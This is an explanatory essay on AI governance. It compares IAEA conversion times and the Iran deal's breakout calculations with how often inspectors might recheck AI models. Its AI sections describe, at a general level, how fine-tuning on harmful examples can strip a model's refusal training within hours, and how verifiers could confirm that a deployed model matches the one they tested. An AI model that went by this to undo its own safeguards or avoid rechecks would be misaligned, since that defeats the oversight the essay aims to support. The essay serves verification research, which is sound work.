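# Nuclear breakout time and IAEA conversion times as models for rechecking AI systems

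## Why compare the timing of nuclear inspections with the checking of AI models?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. It plans its inspections partly around an estimate of how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a bomb. An international agreement on AI would face a similar scheduling problem. Suppose inspectors test a model and find that it refuses to help design a pathogen. The owner can then retrain the model until it stops refusing, so the inspectors have to come back and test it again. The time the retraining takes looks like a natural guide to when they should return.

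IAEA inspection is the most frequently cited model for international AI governance, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). The forum post *If you can't trust then verify* describes the usual argument for it, which is that each technology depends on one scarce resource that inspectors can track (fissile material for bombs and computer chips for AI). Most comparisons between nuclear and AI control do not concern timing. A comparison of timing is narrower, and its validity does not depend on whether chips resemble uranium.

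### Uranium, plutonium and the IAEA's task

Uranium comes out of the ground as a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238, and about 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, today usually by spinning uranium gas in fast centrifuges. Most power reactors need a share of a few per cent, while weapon designers want around 90%. The IAEA classifies enriched uranium as low enriched if the share is below 20% and high enriched if it is 20% or more.

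Plutonium is another route to a bomb. It hardly exists in nature, but it forms inside uranium-fuelled reactors when atoms of uranium-238 absorb neutrons. A state that wants it has to separate it chemically from the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive.

In its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA (2022) classes plutonium and high enriched uranium as "direct use" material, because a state could make a bomb from them without enriching them further or putting them through a reactor. Natural and low enriched uranium need more processing first, so how quickly a state could build a weapon depends heavily on which materials it holds. The IAEA calls the time needed to turn a given form of material into finished metal weapon components "conversion time", and its estimates range from about a week to about a year.

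Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons may run civilian nuclear programmes if they accept IAEA verification of all the nuclear material in them. Inspectors therefore spend most of their time checking legal activities. They watch for diversion, the removal of material from peaceful activities for weapons or for unknown purposes. A state might divert small amounts over months, or take roughly enough for a bomb at once (8 kilograms for plutonium, by the IAEA's estimate). Abrupt diversion leaves inspectors the least time, since the state could start making weapon parts the same day.

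The IAEA tries to deter this through the risk of early detection, but does not claim to be able to stop it. Early detection matters because other governments have far more options if inspectors find that plutonium is missing while the state is still working on it than if they find out once the bomb exists. Inspectors also cannot be everywhere. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, puts the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, an average of little more than two per facility. The agency has to decide which material to check more often, and it uses conversion time to help decide.

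### Models, and what a test result covers

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training, an automatic process in which computers adjust them little by little until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The result is a set of files. Anyone who has the files can copy the model, and can run it with enough hardware.

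A model that has learned from much of the internet will have abilities that its developer does not want to offer to everyone. Safety training is further training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning is extra training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Most of it is harmless, as when a hospital fine-tunes a model to read its medical notes, but fine-tuning on examples of a model obeying harmful requests can remove the refusals. This costs a tiny fraction as much as the original training, and researchers have often done it in hours. Safety training and fine-tuning both change the model's weights, and nothing in the weight files prevents fine-tuning from undoing the changes made by safety training. Under an international agreement, the party that inspectors worry about is often the model's owner, who already has the weights.

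Inspectors cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights. In its brief *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent scientists, judged the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to other parties. Testers therefore assess a model's behaviour by giving it questions and tasks and scoring its responses, and the scores describe the version tested.

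People who work on AI evaluation broadly agree that AI models need rechecking, including in settings far from any treaty. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to reassess a language model whenever its developer deploys an updated version. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of software that estimates a speaker's age from the voice, recommends treating certification as perishable, because a safety validation covers "one model endpoint on one date" and the provider can swap the model behind that endpoint (the network address through which a customer's software reaches the model) without notice.

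*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) proposes that an update to a model should reopen only the parts of an evaluation that it affects. Evaluators can often reuse their task definitions and scoring procedures, but they cannot reuse claims about the model's outputs if the model has changed materially. Those claims are what matter to an inspector who wants to know whether a model still refuses to help with weapons.

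Versions drift apart without any bad faith. Developers often modify their models between the version that outside testers see and the version that customers get, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes. The same paper describes several ways to check that two models are the same:

- The developer can run the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can certify which code is running.
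- The developer can keep a cryptographically secure log of every change to the model, which could also show that one model is a lightly modified copy of another.
- Evaluators can repeat their earlier tests on the deployed model and see whether it performs similarly enough.

Reverification means checking that the model in use is still the version that inspectors tested, or that it still has the properties they found. Confirming that the files have not changed could be quick, at least where inspectors can trust the hardware. Testing a changed model for dangerous abilities takes longer, and somebody has to interpret the results.

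### Two meanings of "safeguards"

Both fields use the word "safeguards", but for nearly opposite things. The IAEA defines its safeguards as the technical means by which it verifies that states are keeping their commitments. They include inspections, seals, cameras and audits of material accounts. These measures help the IAEA detect missing material, while the state that holds the material is responsible for guarding it against theft.

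AI developers use the word "safeguard" for anything that makes a model refuse a harmful task or unable to do it. Such a safeguard works by preventing the harmful answer, so it can succeed without anyone learning of the attempt.

From here on, "nuclear safeguards" means the IAEA's measures for detecting diversion, and "model safeguards" means the training and other measures that keep a model from doing harmful tasks. Conversion time starts when a state takes the material, and nuclear safeguards are meant to detect the diversion within that time. For AI, researchers instead measure the time needed to defeat the model safeguard itself. The AI counterpart of a nuclear safeguard would be the inspector's recheck. Refusal training has no close nuclear equivalent, although one could loosely compare it to the chemical and physical obstacles that make low enriched uranium slow to turn into a weapon.

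### The question

Suppose inspectors have tested a model and recorded exactly which version they tested. That version is the verified snapshot. The removal time is how long a prepared party with the weights needs to undo the model's safeguards to some stated standard. Should inspectors recheck the verified snapshot at intervals derived from its removal time?

The comparison is appealing partly because a measured quantity might constrain a negotiation. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes the talks of early 1963 on a complete ban on nuclear tests, when the Soviet Union had proposed three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. Both figures reflected political judgements about how much uncertainty a government would accept, not seismology, and the talks failed to produce a complete ban. A rule that tied the interval to X would at least give the two sides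 something to measure, though they would still have to agree on how to measure it and how much margin to leave.

Daley also argues that timing matters because inspectors who discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provide "information, not a warning". He is writing about training new models, but the point also applies to altering existing ones.

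Current AI law schedules checks at fixed calendar intervals. Kalkar and colleagues list an Illinois statute that requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028, and a bill in the US Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, that would require assessments every six months. These intervals are sensible for auditing a company, but they have no evident connection to how fast anyone could alter a model.

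Researchers have proposed more flexible schedules. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends checking each claim at a pace that matches how quickly its subject changes, with continuous automated monitoring for the fastest-changing parts, though it finds no consensus on how large a change should trigger a new certification. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) treats evidence about a system as decaying over time, so a stable classifier might keep its approval for years while an AI agent in a shifting market might need a new one within weeks. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) finds that none of the AI governance documents it examines properly state when their claims expire. It contrasts them with DO-330, an aviation standard for software tools, under which an approval lapses unless the applicant shows that it still holds.

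These proposals mostly deal with ordinary changes, such as updates, new tools and new users. An interval derived from removal time instead assumes that the owner may want to alter the model between visits and hide the change. It depends on the fastest change a determined party could make, however rarely anyone makes it. The IAEA likewise plans around conversion time, which assumes that a state has already built the conversion facilities, rehearsed the process and finished every other part of the bomb.

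No international AI agreement contains a rule of this kind. The United States and China came closest in September 2026, when they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). These arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement, and Lonergan concludes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) that they are not arms control. On 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues still wrote in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026) that workable arrangements between the two countries needed further research and testing. Governments have not adopted proposals for a stricter regime, such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

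### A time taken as given and a time made longer

Nuclear diplomacy has used time in two ways, which discussions of AI can easily confuse. In one, the IAEA treats conversion time as a given, determined by chemistry, metallurgy and the starting material, and schedules its inspections to match. Inspectors come more often if a state holds material that it could convert quickly.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), worked the other way round, because its limits were set to produce a chosen length of time. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) counts it among the nuclear agreements that were not formal treaties. The deal's negotiators cared about breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb, not counting the time needed to build the bomb. They agreed that about a year was acceptable and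 limited Iran's enrichment programme until the calculated breakout time reached that length.

The two quantities also cover different stages of making a bomb. Breakout time ends when the state has the weapons-grade material, while conversion time runs until that material has been made into finished metal parts. They overlap when a state starts from low enriched uranium, because the IAEA's conversion time then has to include the further enrichment.

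An AI agreement could follow either approach. It could take removal time as given and have inspectors return often enough to catch an alteration. If removal took a few hours, they would have to check several times a day or continuously. The agreement could instead restrict what the owner may do with the weights and the computers that hold them, so that an alteration takes longer and less frequent checks are justified.

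## How does the IAEA turn conversion time into an inspection schedule?

The IAEA first decides how much material is roughly enough for a bomb, which it calls a significant quantity, and estimates the conversion time for that material. From the conversion time it derives a detection time, the longest that a diversion should go unnoticed. It then sets a timeliness detection goal for each broad category of material, and inspectors plan their visits to meet those goals. Chemistry and metallurgy largely determine the conversion time, but the goals and visits depend much more on budgets, on how much disruption plant operators will accept, and on judgements about how a cheating state would behave.

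### From a bomb's worth of material to finished parts

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for high enriched uranium. For low enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, about the amount in 10 tonnes of natural uranium. These figures allow for material that a state would lose during manufacture, so they are larger than the critical mass, the minimum needed for an explosive chain reaction. Inspectors need such a threshold because nobody can account for every gram in a large plant. In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) put the uncertainty in measuring bulk material at around 1%, which can exceed a significant quantity at a large plant.

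The conversion times and goals below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001), the edition before the current one.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Timeliness detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure compounds, unused mixed fuel or scrap | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or high enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
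| Low enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Metal is quickest because the state only has to cast and machine it. A compound such as plutonium oxide must first be chemically converted to metal. The IAEA gives compounds a range of one to three weeks, with pure compounds towards the lower end and scrap towards the upper end. Irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium take longer still because they need more processing.

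The estimates assume that the state has finished all its preparations, including building its conversion plants, possibly in secret, and assembling and testing the non-nuclear parts of the bomb. They also assume that it has rehearsed the conversion process, perhaps by making dummy parts from a substitute material.

Conversion time does not include moving diverted material to the conversion plant, assembling the bomb, or anything after that. A state without a hidden plant would need longer than the table suggests, and even a fully prepared state would not have a working weapon by the end of the conversion time. The estimates therefore err on the short side, which is sensible because the IAEA cannot see what a state has built in secret. Its standard inspection rules are based on the premise that it cannot rule out such preparations, so it does not have to show that a given state has made them.

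Removal time also assumes a prepared party. A figure for an AI model would mean little without a similar list of what the party already has, such as training data, working code and access to chips.

### Setting the goals

In 2001 the IAEA defined detection time as the maximum time inspectors may take to detect a diversion, and wanted it to correspond "approximately" to conversion time. That wording allows considerable leeway. In its 1983 booklet, the IAEA had asked for a detection time of the same order of magnitude as the conversion time, meaning a factor of one to three.

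The timeliness detection goals use the 1983 tolerance unevenly. For irradiated fuel and low enriched uranium, the goal equals the longest conversion time in the range. For metal, it is at least three times the conversion time, which is at the edge of the tolerance. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, says the goals are based on detecting a diversion within the minimum time needed to make a bomb. That is a fair account of the intention, but the one-month goal for metal does not achieve it if conversion takes ten days.

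The IAEA's inspection goals for plutonium and high enriched uranium seem to have been shorter once. In 1983 the agency gave them as two to three weeks. But the retired IAEA official Larrimore, in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*, recalls that the goals set in the 1970s were modified only once in 40 years. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless two to three weeks was a target for particular plants and one month was the general rule.

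From 1991 the IAEA applied the goals through its Safeguards Criteria, a rulebook that lists what inspectors should check at each type of facility, how thoroughly and how often. For each accounting period, usually a year, inspectors had to count the full stock to establish that no significant quantity had gone missing. Between counts, they had to check often enough to detect an abrupt diversion within the timeliness goal. This meant checking stores of separated plutonium roughly every month and spent fuel ponds every three months. By 1983 inspectors were already reviewing film from cameras over these ponds every two to three months.

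Inspectors who arrive on time may still miss what they are looking for. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), a paper for its governing board, lists the detection probabilities in the Criteria as 20%, 50% or 90%, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection. Planners reserve the higher probabilities for direct use material. The IAEA therefore has to choose both how often to inspect and how much to do on each visit. A schedule for rechecking AI models would have to set both too, because frequent rechecks help little if the test usually misses an altered model.

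### The 1977 advice

The model agreement that the IAEA drew up in 1970 for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets the objective as the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, but defines neither phrase. The task of defining them later went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside consultants to the IAEA.

SAGSI sent the IAEA its figures in 1977, after several years of work. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that the group described them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and that the IAEA accepted them on that basis. In 1983 the IAEA wrote that nobody could deduce such parameters from "physical or technical axioms", that policy had to play a part in choosing them, and that the conversion times were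 "obviously rough approximations". It intended to keep the goals only until better ones were available.

The provisional figures lasted for decades, though some details changed. The 1983 booklet gives the conversion time for natural and low enriched uranium as about a year, while the later table gives three to twelve months. The one-year goal for that material was not shortened to match. A provisional figure can evidently stay in place once inspectors and plant operators have adapted to it and budgets are built around it, and negotiators of an AI agreement should probably expect the same of whatever interval they write down first.

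### Cochran's criticism

Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, presented his paper at a conference in London in October 2005. He disputes only part of the table. He accepts its estimate of 7–10 days for metal and tests it against Little Boy, the uranium bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima in August 1945.

The plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, produced the high enriched uranium and shipped it in batches to the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico. Cochran estimates that Oak Ridge had produced about 67 kilograms by 14 July, only 3 kilograms more than went into the bomb, so it probably didn't have enough before then. Shipments took about two days. The last six finished uranium parts left Albuquerque by plane on the morning of 26 July, so Los Alamos made the last parts in nine days or less. The bomb's non-nuclear parts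 were already assembled and tested, as the IAEA's estimate assumes.

This check is rough because it relies on reconstructed production figures and covers only the last few parts, and Los Alamos could have made others from earlier batches. But Little Boy used more than one significant quantity and had several uranium parts, while the kind of bomb implied by the IAEA's 25 kilograms would need only one or two. The Los Alamos record makes 7–10 days look plausible for a state that has everything ready.

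Given that estimate, Cochran finds the one-month goal "puzzling". A state that took uranium metal on the first of the month could have finished parts by the eleventh, and inspectors who found the loss on the thirtieth would still have met their goal. He adds that inspections were less frequent than the goals called for because the agency was short of resources and member states resisted more visits. In support, he cites a 2004 study by Gilinsky, Miller and Hubbard of light water reactors, the most common type of power reactor.

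Cochran also considers the goal too short because it leaves other governments too little time to act. Even if inspectors noticed the loss on the first day, ten days would not be enough for diplomatic pressure to work. He doubts that it would be enough even for IAEA staff to report to the agency's Board of Governors and for the Board to report to the UN Security Council. A month would not be enough either. More frequent inspection would address the gap between the goal and the conversion time, but it could not lengthen the conversion time.

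He also thinks the upper end of the table's range for compounds is too long, because a small shielded laboratory could turn several significant quantities of plutonium into metal in a few days. He accepts one to three months for irradiated fuel, except in a state that already runs a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from spent fuel. Measurement errors at such plants amount to 0.5–1% of the throughput, so he estimates that a state could hide the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium at a large commercial plant in about a month. The state would then have a separated compound, so its conversion time would be one to three weeks.

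Low enriched uranium raises a similar difficulty, because Cochran estimates that a state with a small secret enrichment plant could convert it in weeks to months, depending on the plant's size and technology. The state would save over 80% of the enrichment work needed with natural uranium by starting with reactor fuel that is already 4% uranium-235 and discarding more of the uranium-235 as waste. Cochran also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and high enriched uranium are about eight times too large, and that lowering them could change the conversion times.

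These points suggest that conversion time depends on the country as well as the material. The same fuel rod could be months from a weapon in one country and weeks in another, depending on which plants each country has. Removal time for an AI model will likewise depend on the data, code and hardware that a party already has, as well as on the model.

Cochran recommends setting each detection goal at the lower end of the conversion time. He does not expect even that to be enough for the most dangerous materials, so he proposes barring states without nuclear weapons from having a significant quantity of separated plutonium or high enriched uranium, or any enrichment plants or pilot-scale reprocessing plants. *Is the IAEA's Safeguards Strategic Plan Sufficient*, a later working paper, similarly concludes that early detection is impracticable once a country has ready access to nuclear explosives.

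### Why the IAEA accepted the gap

The IAEA had set out its reasons 22 years before Cochran's paper. The most concrete was that a full inventory interrupts production. The operator has to stop the plant, clean out the equipment and, ideally, turn whatever is inside into a form that inspectors can measure accurately. This often takes more than seven to ten days, and if inspectors demanded a full inventory that often, the plant would never produce anything. The IAEA thought four shutdowns a year was the practical limit, and most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two. Between full inventories, the IAEA used partial counts, seals, cameras and, at some larger plants, inspectors who stayed on site.

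The IAEA's agreements also forbid it to interfere unduly in the running of nuclear plants and require it to keep the number and length of routine inspections to the minimum the job requires. For these reasons, the IAEA treats the detection time as a guideline and expects that both it and the operator can meet the goal for an individual plant with reasonable effort.

Another reason is that the IAEA considered abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a large amount at once, less likely than the slow removal of small amounts. Short detection times matter mainly for abrupt diversion. A state that took several bombs' worth at once would know that the next inventory would expose it. It could instead withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice, which would end the inspections required by that treaty without any cheating. This argument is weaker than the one about inventories.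 A state in a hurry may not mind exposure in a month if it will have its weapon parts in ten days, and it would not want to give its opponents three months' warning by withdrawing. The IAEA conceded that the number of countries able to carry out an abrupt diversion was bound to grow.

Money also limited inspections. The IAEA agrees with each state how many days of routine inspection a facility should receive. It delivered 39% of the agreed total in 1979 and about 54% in 1981, even though its safeguards budget grew from $1.2 million in 1970 to $31 million in 1982. It concentrated inspections on the plants with the most weapons-usable material and cut back at less sensitive ones.

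By 2000 the record was much better. *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017), a paper from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, draws on the IAEA's internal reports for that year. Of 276 facilities with direct use material, 85% fully met their timeliness goals and another 7% partially met them, which required inspectors to have done the necessary checks in more than 70% of the intervals. So by then Cochran's complaint about missed inspections applied to a minority of facilities. These figures don't affect his complaint about the goal itself, since a plant could fully meet a one-month goal while holding metal that takes ten days to convert.

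Outsiders can no longer follow these figures. According to the FDD paper, by 2010 the IAEA had stopped reporting timeliness separately from its other targets in its annual report, and the 2015 report omitted whether inspectors had met their goals, although the agency's guidelines still set minimum timeliness goals for facilities and states.

### From a fixed table to a plan for each state

The 2022 edition of the glossary repeats the conversion times unchanged, but it moves the assumptions about hidden plants and rehearsals from the definition of detection time to the definition of conversion time. In the 2001 edition, these assumptions applied only where the IAEA had not concluded that a state was free of undeclared nuclear material and activities. The 2022 edition removes that restriction.

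In 2001, the IAEA defined detection time as the longest that a diversion might go unnoticed, which limited how long inspectors could take. Its 2022 definition is an estimate of the time available to detect a step toward a weapon, such as the time between the diversion and the end of the process. The estimate is based on how long the state would take, and planners have to decide what to do about it.

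The 2001 glossary defined the timeliness detection goal, but the corresponding chapter of the 2022 edition, on concepts and measures, has no entry for it and does not give the figures of one month, three months and one year. The figures may still be in use, because the IAEA listed all three as part of the Safeguards Criteria in 2014, and the 2022 glossary describes the Criteria as the main basis for planning in any state that has no plan of its own.

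By the end of 2019, the IAEA (2020) had drawn up individual plans, called state-level approaches, for 131 states. Among states whose agreements cover all their nuclear material, these 131 held 97% of the material under safeguards.

To write such a plan, analysts work out every technically plausible route the state could take to weapons-usable material, and break each route into steps. The IAEA's 2014 paper gives the example of a state with a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. The state might divert uranium from the plant, shape it into targets at a secret workshop, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and extract the plutonium somewhere else. Inspectors could detect the scheme at any of these steps. The analysts rank the steps by factors such as the state's technical abilities, how close the material is to weapons use, and how well the agency could detect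 the step. They use this ranking to decide how frequent and intensive the checks should be. The IAEA's rules exclude any judgement about whether the state intends to follow such a route.

The agency made the change partly because the Criteria had encouraged inspectors to complete a list of tasks "mechanistically" instead of asking what the tasks were for. In 2014, however, it still planned to base inspections of declared facilities mainly on the Criteria in states that it had not yet cleared of undeclared activities.

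Where the IAEA has cleared a state, it can allow longer intervals between inspections. The only modification Larrimore mentions extended the timeliness goal for spent fuel at reactors in such states from three months to a year. The conversion time for spent fuel stayed at one to three months, but the IAEA no longer assumed that a secret reprocessing plant might already exist, because it now expected to detect preparations for building or running one. The longer interval depends on those preparations being large and slow enough to notice. An AI agreement could copy this approach only if inspectors could also detect preparations to alter a model.

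State-level planning also puts more weight on finding undeclared activities. The old chain from conversion time to inspection schedule gives little help with these, because conversion time starts when known material goes missing from a known place. Larrimore asks on what basis the IAEA could decide how often to look for a plant that may not exist, and whether it could legally justify such a schedule to the governments that would have to support it.

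## How was the Iran deal's one-year breakout time calculated, and what was it for?

Iran's breakout time was how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. In 2015, this depended mainly on how many centrifuges Iran could run, how well they worked and how much partly enriched uranium it already held, all of which the JCPOA limited.

The breakout time ends when Iran has the uranium as uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges process. *Understanding Breakout Calculations*, published by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supported the deal, lists the remaining work. Iran would have to turn the gas into powder, make the metal core from it, assemble the other parts and fit the weapon to a missile. The association expects this to take several months or longer. The IAEA's conversion time for uranium compounds is shorter, at one to three weeks,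 because the IAEA assumes that the country is fully prepared.

### Measuring the work of enrichment

A centrifuge plant splits its uranium feed into a product with a larger share of uranium-235 and waste, called tails, with a smaller share. Separative work units (SWU) measure how much separation the plant has done. Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, does about one SWU a year.

The newsletter post *Coming Up Short* (2026) explains the calculation. Suppose that F kilograms of feed yield P kilograms of product and T kilograms of tails, and that f, p and t are the shares of uranium-235 in each. The plant neither creates nor destroys uranium, so:

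F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

The separative work is then:

SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V measures how completely the two isotopes in a kilogram of uranium are separated. It is zero for an even mixture and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope.

Making 25 kilograms of 90% uranium (the product) from natural uranium (the feed, at 0.711%), with tails of 0.4%, takes about 7,200 kilograms of feed by the first two equations. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.473 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so the work comes to about 4,260 SWU, or 170 per kilogram of product. A spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin, which Simon Henderson describes for the Washington Institute, an American think tank, gives the same figure per kilogram.

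Other reasonable assumptions raise the total. The IAEA's significant quantity is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in nearly 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%. A plant can use less natural uranium by leaving only 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails, but it then needs about 193 SWU per kilogram. One bomb's worth therefore takes about 4,300 to 5,400 SWU. Olli Heinonen, a former head of nuclear safeguards at the IAEA, uses about 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. If each IR-1 produces one SWU per year, 5,000 of them would take about a year to produce that much.

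### How stocks and better machines shorten the time

Doubling the number of centrifuges halves the time. A stock of enriched uranium also saves more time than its modest enrichment level suggests. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 3.67%, a typical level for reactor fuel, a plant has to remove about 810 of the other atoms. Removing another 155 brings the mixture to 20%, and only 27 more have to go to reach 90%. (This ignores the uranium-235 that ends up in the tails.)

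Garwin's spreadsheet shows the same pattern in separative work units (SWU). Producing a kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes 170 SWU from natural uranium, 63 from reactor-grade uranium enriched to 3.67%, and 18 from uranium enriched to 19.75%. A state with reactor-grade uranium has therefore done over 60% of the work, and a state with 20% enriched uranium has done about 90%.

Heinonen worked out several cases while the talks were still going on:

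| IR-1 centrifuges running | From natural uranium | With a stock at about 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | about 3 months | 4–6 weeks |
| 9,000 | 6–7 months | 3 months |
| 6,500 | about 9 months | 7–8 months (stock cut to 500 kg) |

Iran was running about 9,000 IR-1s at the time and had several tonnes of enriched gas, so officials put its breakout time at two to three months. It had also installed about 1,000 newer IR-2m centrifuges. Heinonen rates each at five SWU a year, though they achieved about 3.7 when linked together in production, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iran's Long-Term Centrifuge Enrichment Plan* (2016).

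### The limits in the deal

The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* describes the main restrictions on uranium:

- Iran could enrich with no more than 5,060 IR-1s for ten years, all of them at its Natanz plant. In July 2015 it had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, about 10,200 of them enriching uranium. The surplus went into storage under IAEA seal.
- For 15 years, Iran could not enrich above 3.67% or hold more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. It had about 10,000 kilograms before the deal.
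- Iran had to store its IR-2m machines. It could test a few more advanced types, but could not keep the uranium they enriched.

Iran also had to keep uranium out of its underground enrichment plant at Fordow for 15 years, and to rebuild an unfinished reactor at Arak so that it would make very little plutonium.

Dividing 5,000 SWU by 5,060 machines gives a year, but this leaves out the permitted stock. That stock is 300 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, about a third of which is fluorine, so it holds roughly 200 kilograms of uranium. On Garwin's figures, starting with it saves about 800 SWU, or two months of work for the permitted machines, which leaves nine or ten months.

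*Coming Up Short* reaches a similar result using a different method. In its model, Iran starts with 300 kilograms of 3.67% uranium and 5,000 SWU of capacity, and installs about 340 more IR-1s each month. By the end of the seventh month, Iran has the 1,000 kilograms of 3.67% uranium it needs, and enriching this to 90% takes just under two more months. Adding time to rearrange the centrifuges for the higher enrichment level brings the total from about nine months to "closer to a year", though by the post's own account this step involves "some hand-waving".

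So the published one-year estimate seems to have allowed for engineering delays as well as enrichment time. Government analysts used more detailed models. Davenport and Masterson's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (Arms Control Association, 2020) cites a *New York Times* report that the United States had its own set of IR-1 centrifuges for testing its assumptions. But Heinonen, who estimated seven to eight months for a slightly larger programme, complained that outsiders did not know which parameters the US government had used.

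The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. The Arms Control Association expected it to last through year 13, on the understanding that any advanced centrifuges Iran introduced after year ten would replace IR-1s of equal capacity. In 2016, after seeing Iran's confidential enrichment plan, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by year 13. Under the plan, Iran would install 2,500 to 3,500 IR-2m or similar centrifuges during years 11 to 13, along with two groups of more advanced machines. Capacity would roughly triple, from about 5,000 to about 14,600 SWU a year, so the institute divided twelve months by three. It warned that such simple scaling might underestimate the time, but its estimate is still the better guide to year 13 because it is based on the plan itself.

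### Why a year?

Secretary of State John Kerry repeatedly promised to extend Iran's breakout time from "about two months" to "a minimum of a year", according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), an American think tank critical of the talks. The negotiators reasoned that twelve months would be enough to detect a violation and respond before Iran could build a weapon, as the National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* summarises their position before arguing against it. In *Inflection Point*, a think-tank report on the negotiations, Kahl had similarly defined a breakout capability as the ability to produce material for a weapon so quickly or secretly that other countries could not detect it and respond in time.

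Heinonen says the breakout time has to cover the detection time plus the "action time" required to bring Iran back into compliance. Action time is the response time, the interval between detecting a violation and an action that stops or reverses it. The IAEA's timeliness goals include no time for a response, which was one of Cochran's complaints about them.

Heinonen's estimates of detection time depend on whether Iran tries to hide a violation. If it does not, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's Board of Governors would need another week or two to act. Detecting a concealed violation takes longer because the agency relies on environmental samples, which are traces of material that inspectors collect for laboratory analysis. Results take at least two months, and a second round of samples and explanations takes at least another month. Heinonen thought this would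 leave three or four months to act. He was apparently subtracting the detection time from the breakout time of seven or eight months he had calculated for the deal then under discussion, since a full year would leave eight or nine.

Robert Einhorn, the State Department's special adviser on non-proliferation until June 2013, described the plan more fully in a report for Brookings, *Preventing a Nuclear-Armed Iran* (2014). He argued that early detection and a longer breakout time would not deter Iran unless its leaders also expected a damaging response. He wanted much of that response prepared in advance:

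- The UN Security Council would commit itself to meeting urgently if Iran broke out.
- The United States would announce that it would seek to restore old sanctions and add new ones.
- The president would declare himself ready to use force if other efforts failed, and Congress would authorise this beforehand.

Preparing the response in advance would also make it faster, leaving more of the one-year breakout time to spare. Einhorn's larger aim was to convince Iran's leaders that the route to a bomb was "too detectable, too lengthy, and too risky" to attempt.

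None of this explains why the figure was twelve months rather than nine or fifteen. The Common Dreams article *US Political Breakout Demand Could Derail Iran Nuclear Talks* (2014) reports that Einhorn had asked for "a minimum of 6 to 12 months". FPRI quotes a political explanation from Gary Samore, who had coordinated White House arms control policy during Obama's first term. He said the administration needed a year "in order to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies". Both explanations can be true, since negotiators had good reasons to want several more months and a year was a figure the public could remember.

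Richard Nephew helped write the American factsheet on the 2013 interim deal. In Brookings' *Based on breakout timelines, the world is better off*, he conceded that people could reasonably disagree about whether a dash for one bomb was a realistic enough risk to base a policy on. Breakout time had still become "a measure of merit", and he thought the Iran deal did well on that measure.

### Would Iran have used only the permitted machines?

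The twelve-month estimate assumed that Iran would not bring its stored IR-2m centrifuges back into use. The Institute for Science and International Security thought Iran probably would, and that breakout would then take seven months. A thousand IR-2m machines at 3.7 SWU each would raise Iran's capacity by nearly three-quarters. If Iran could install them at once, breakout time would fall from twelve months to about seven, which supports the institute's estimate.

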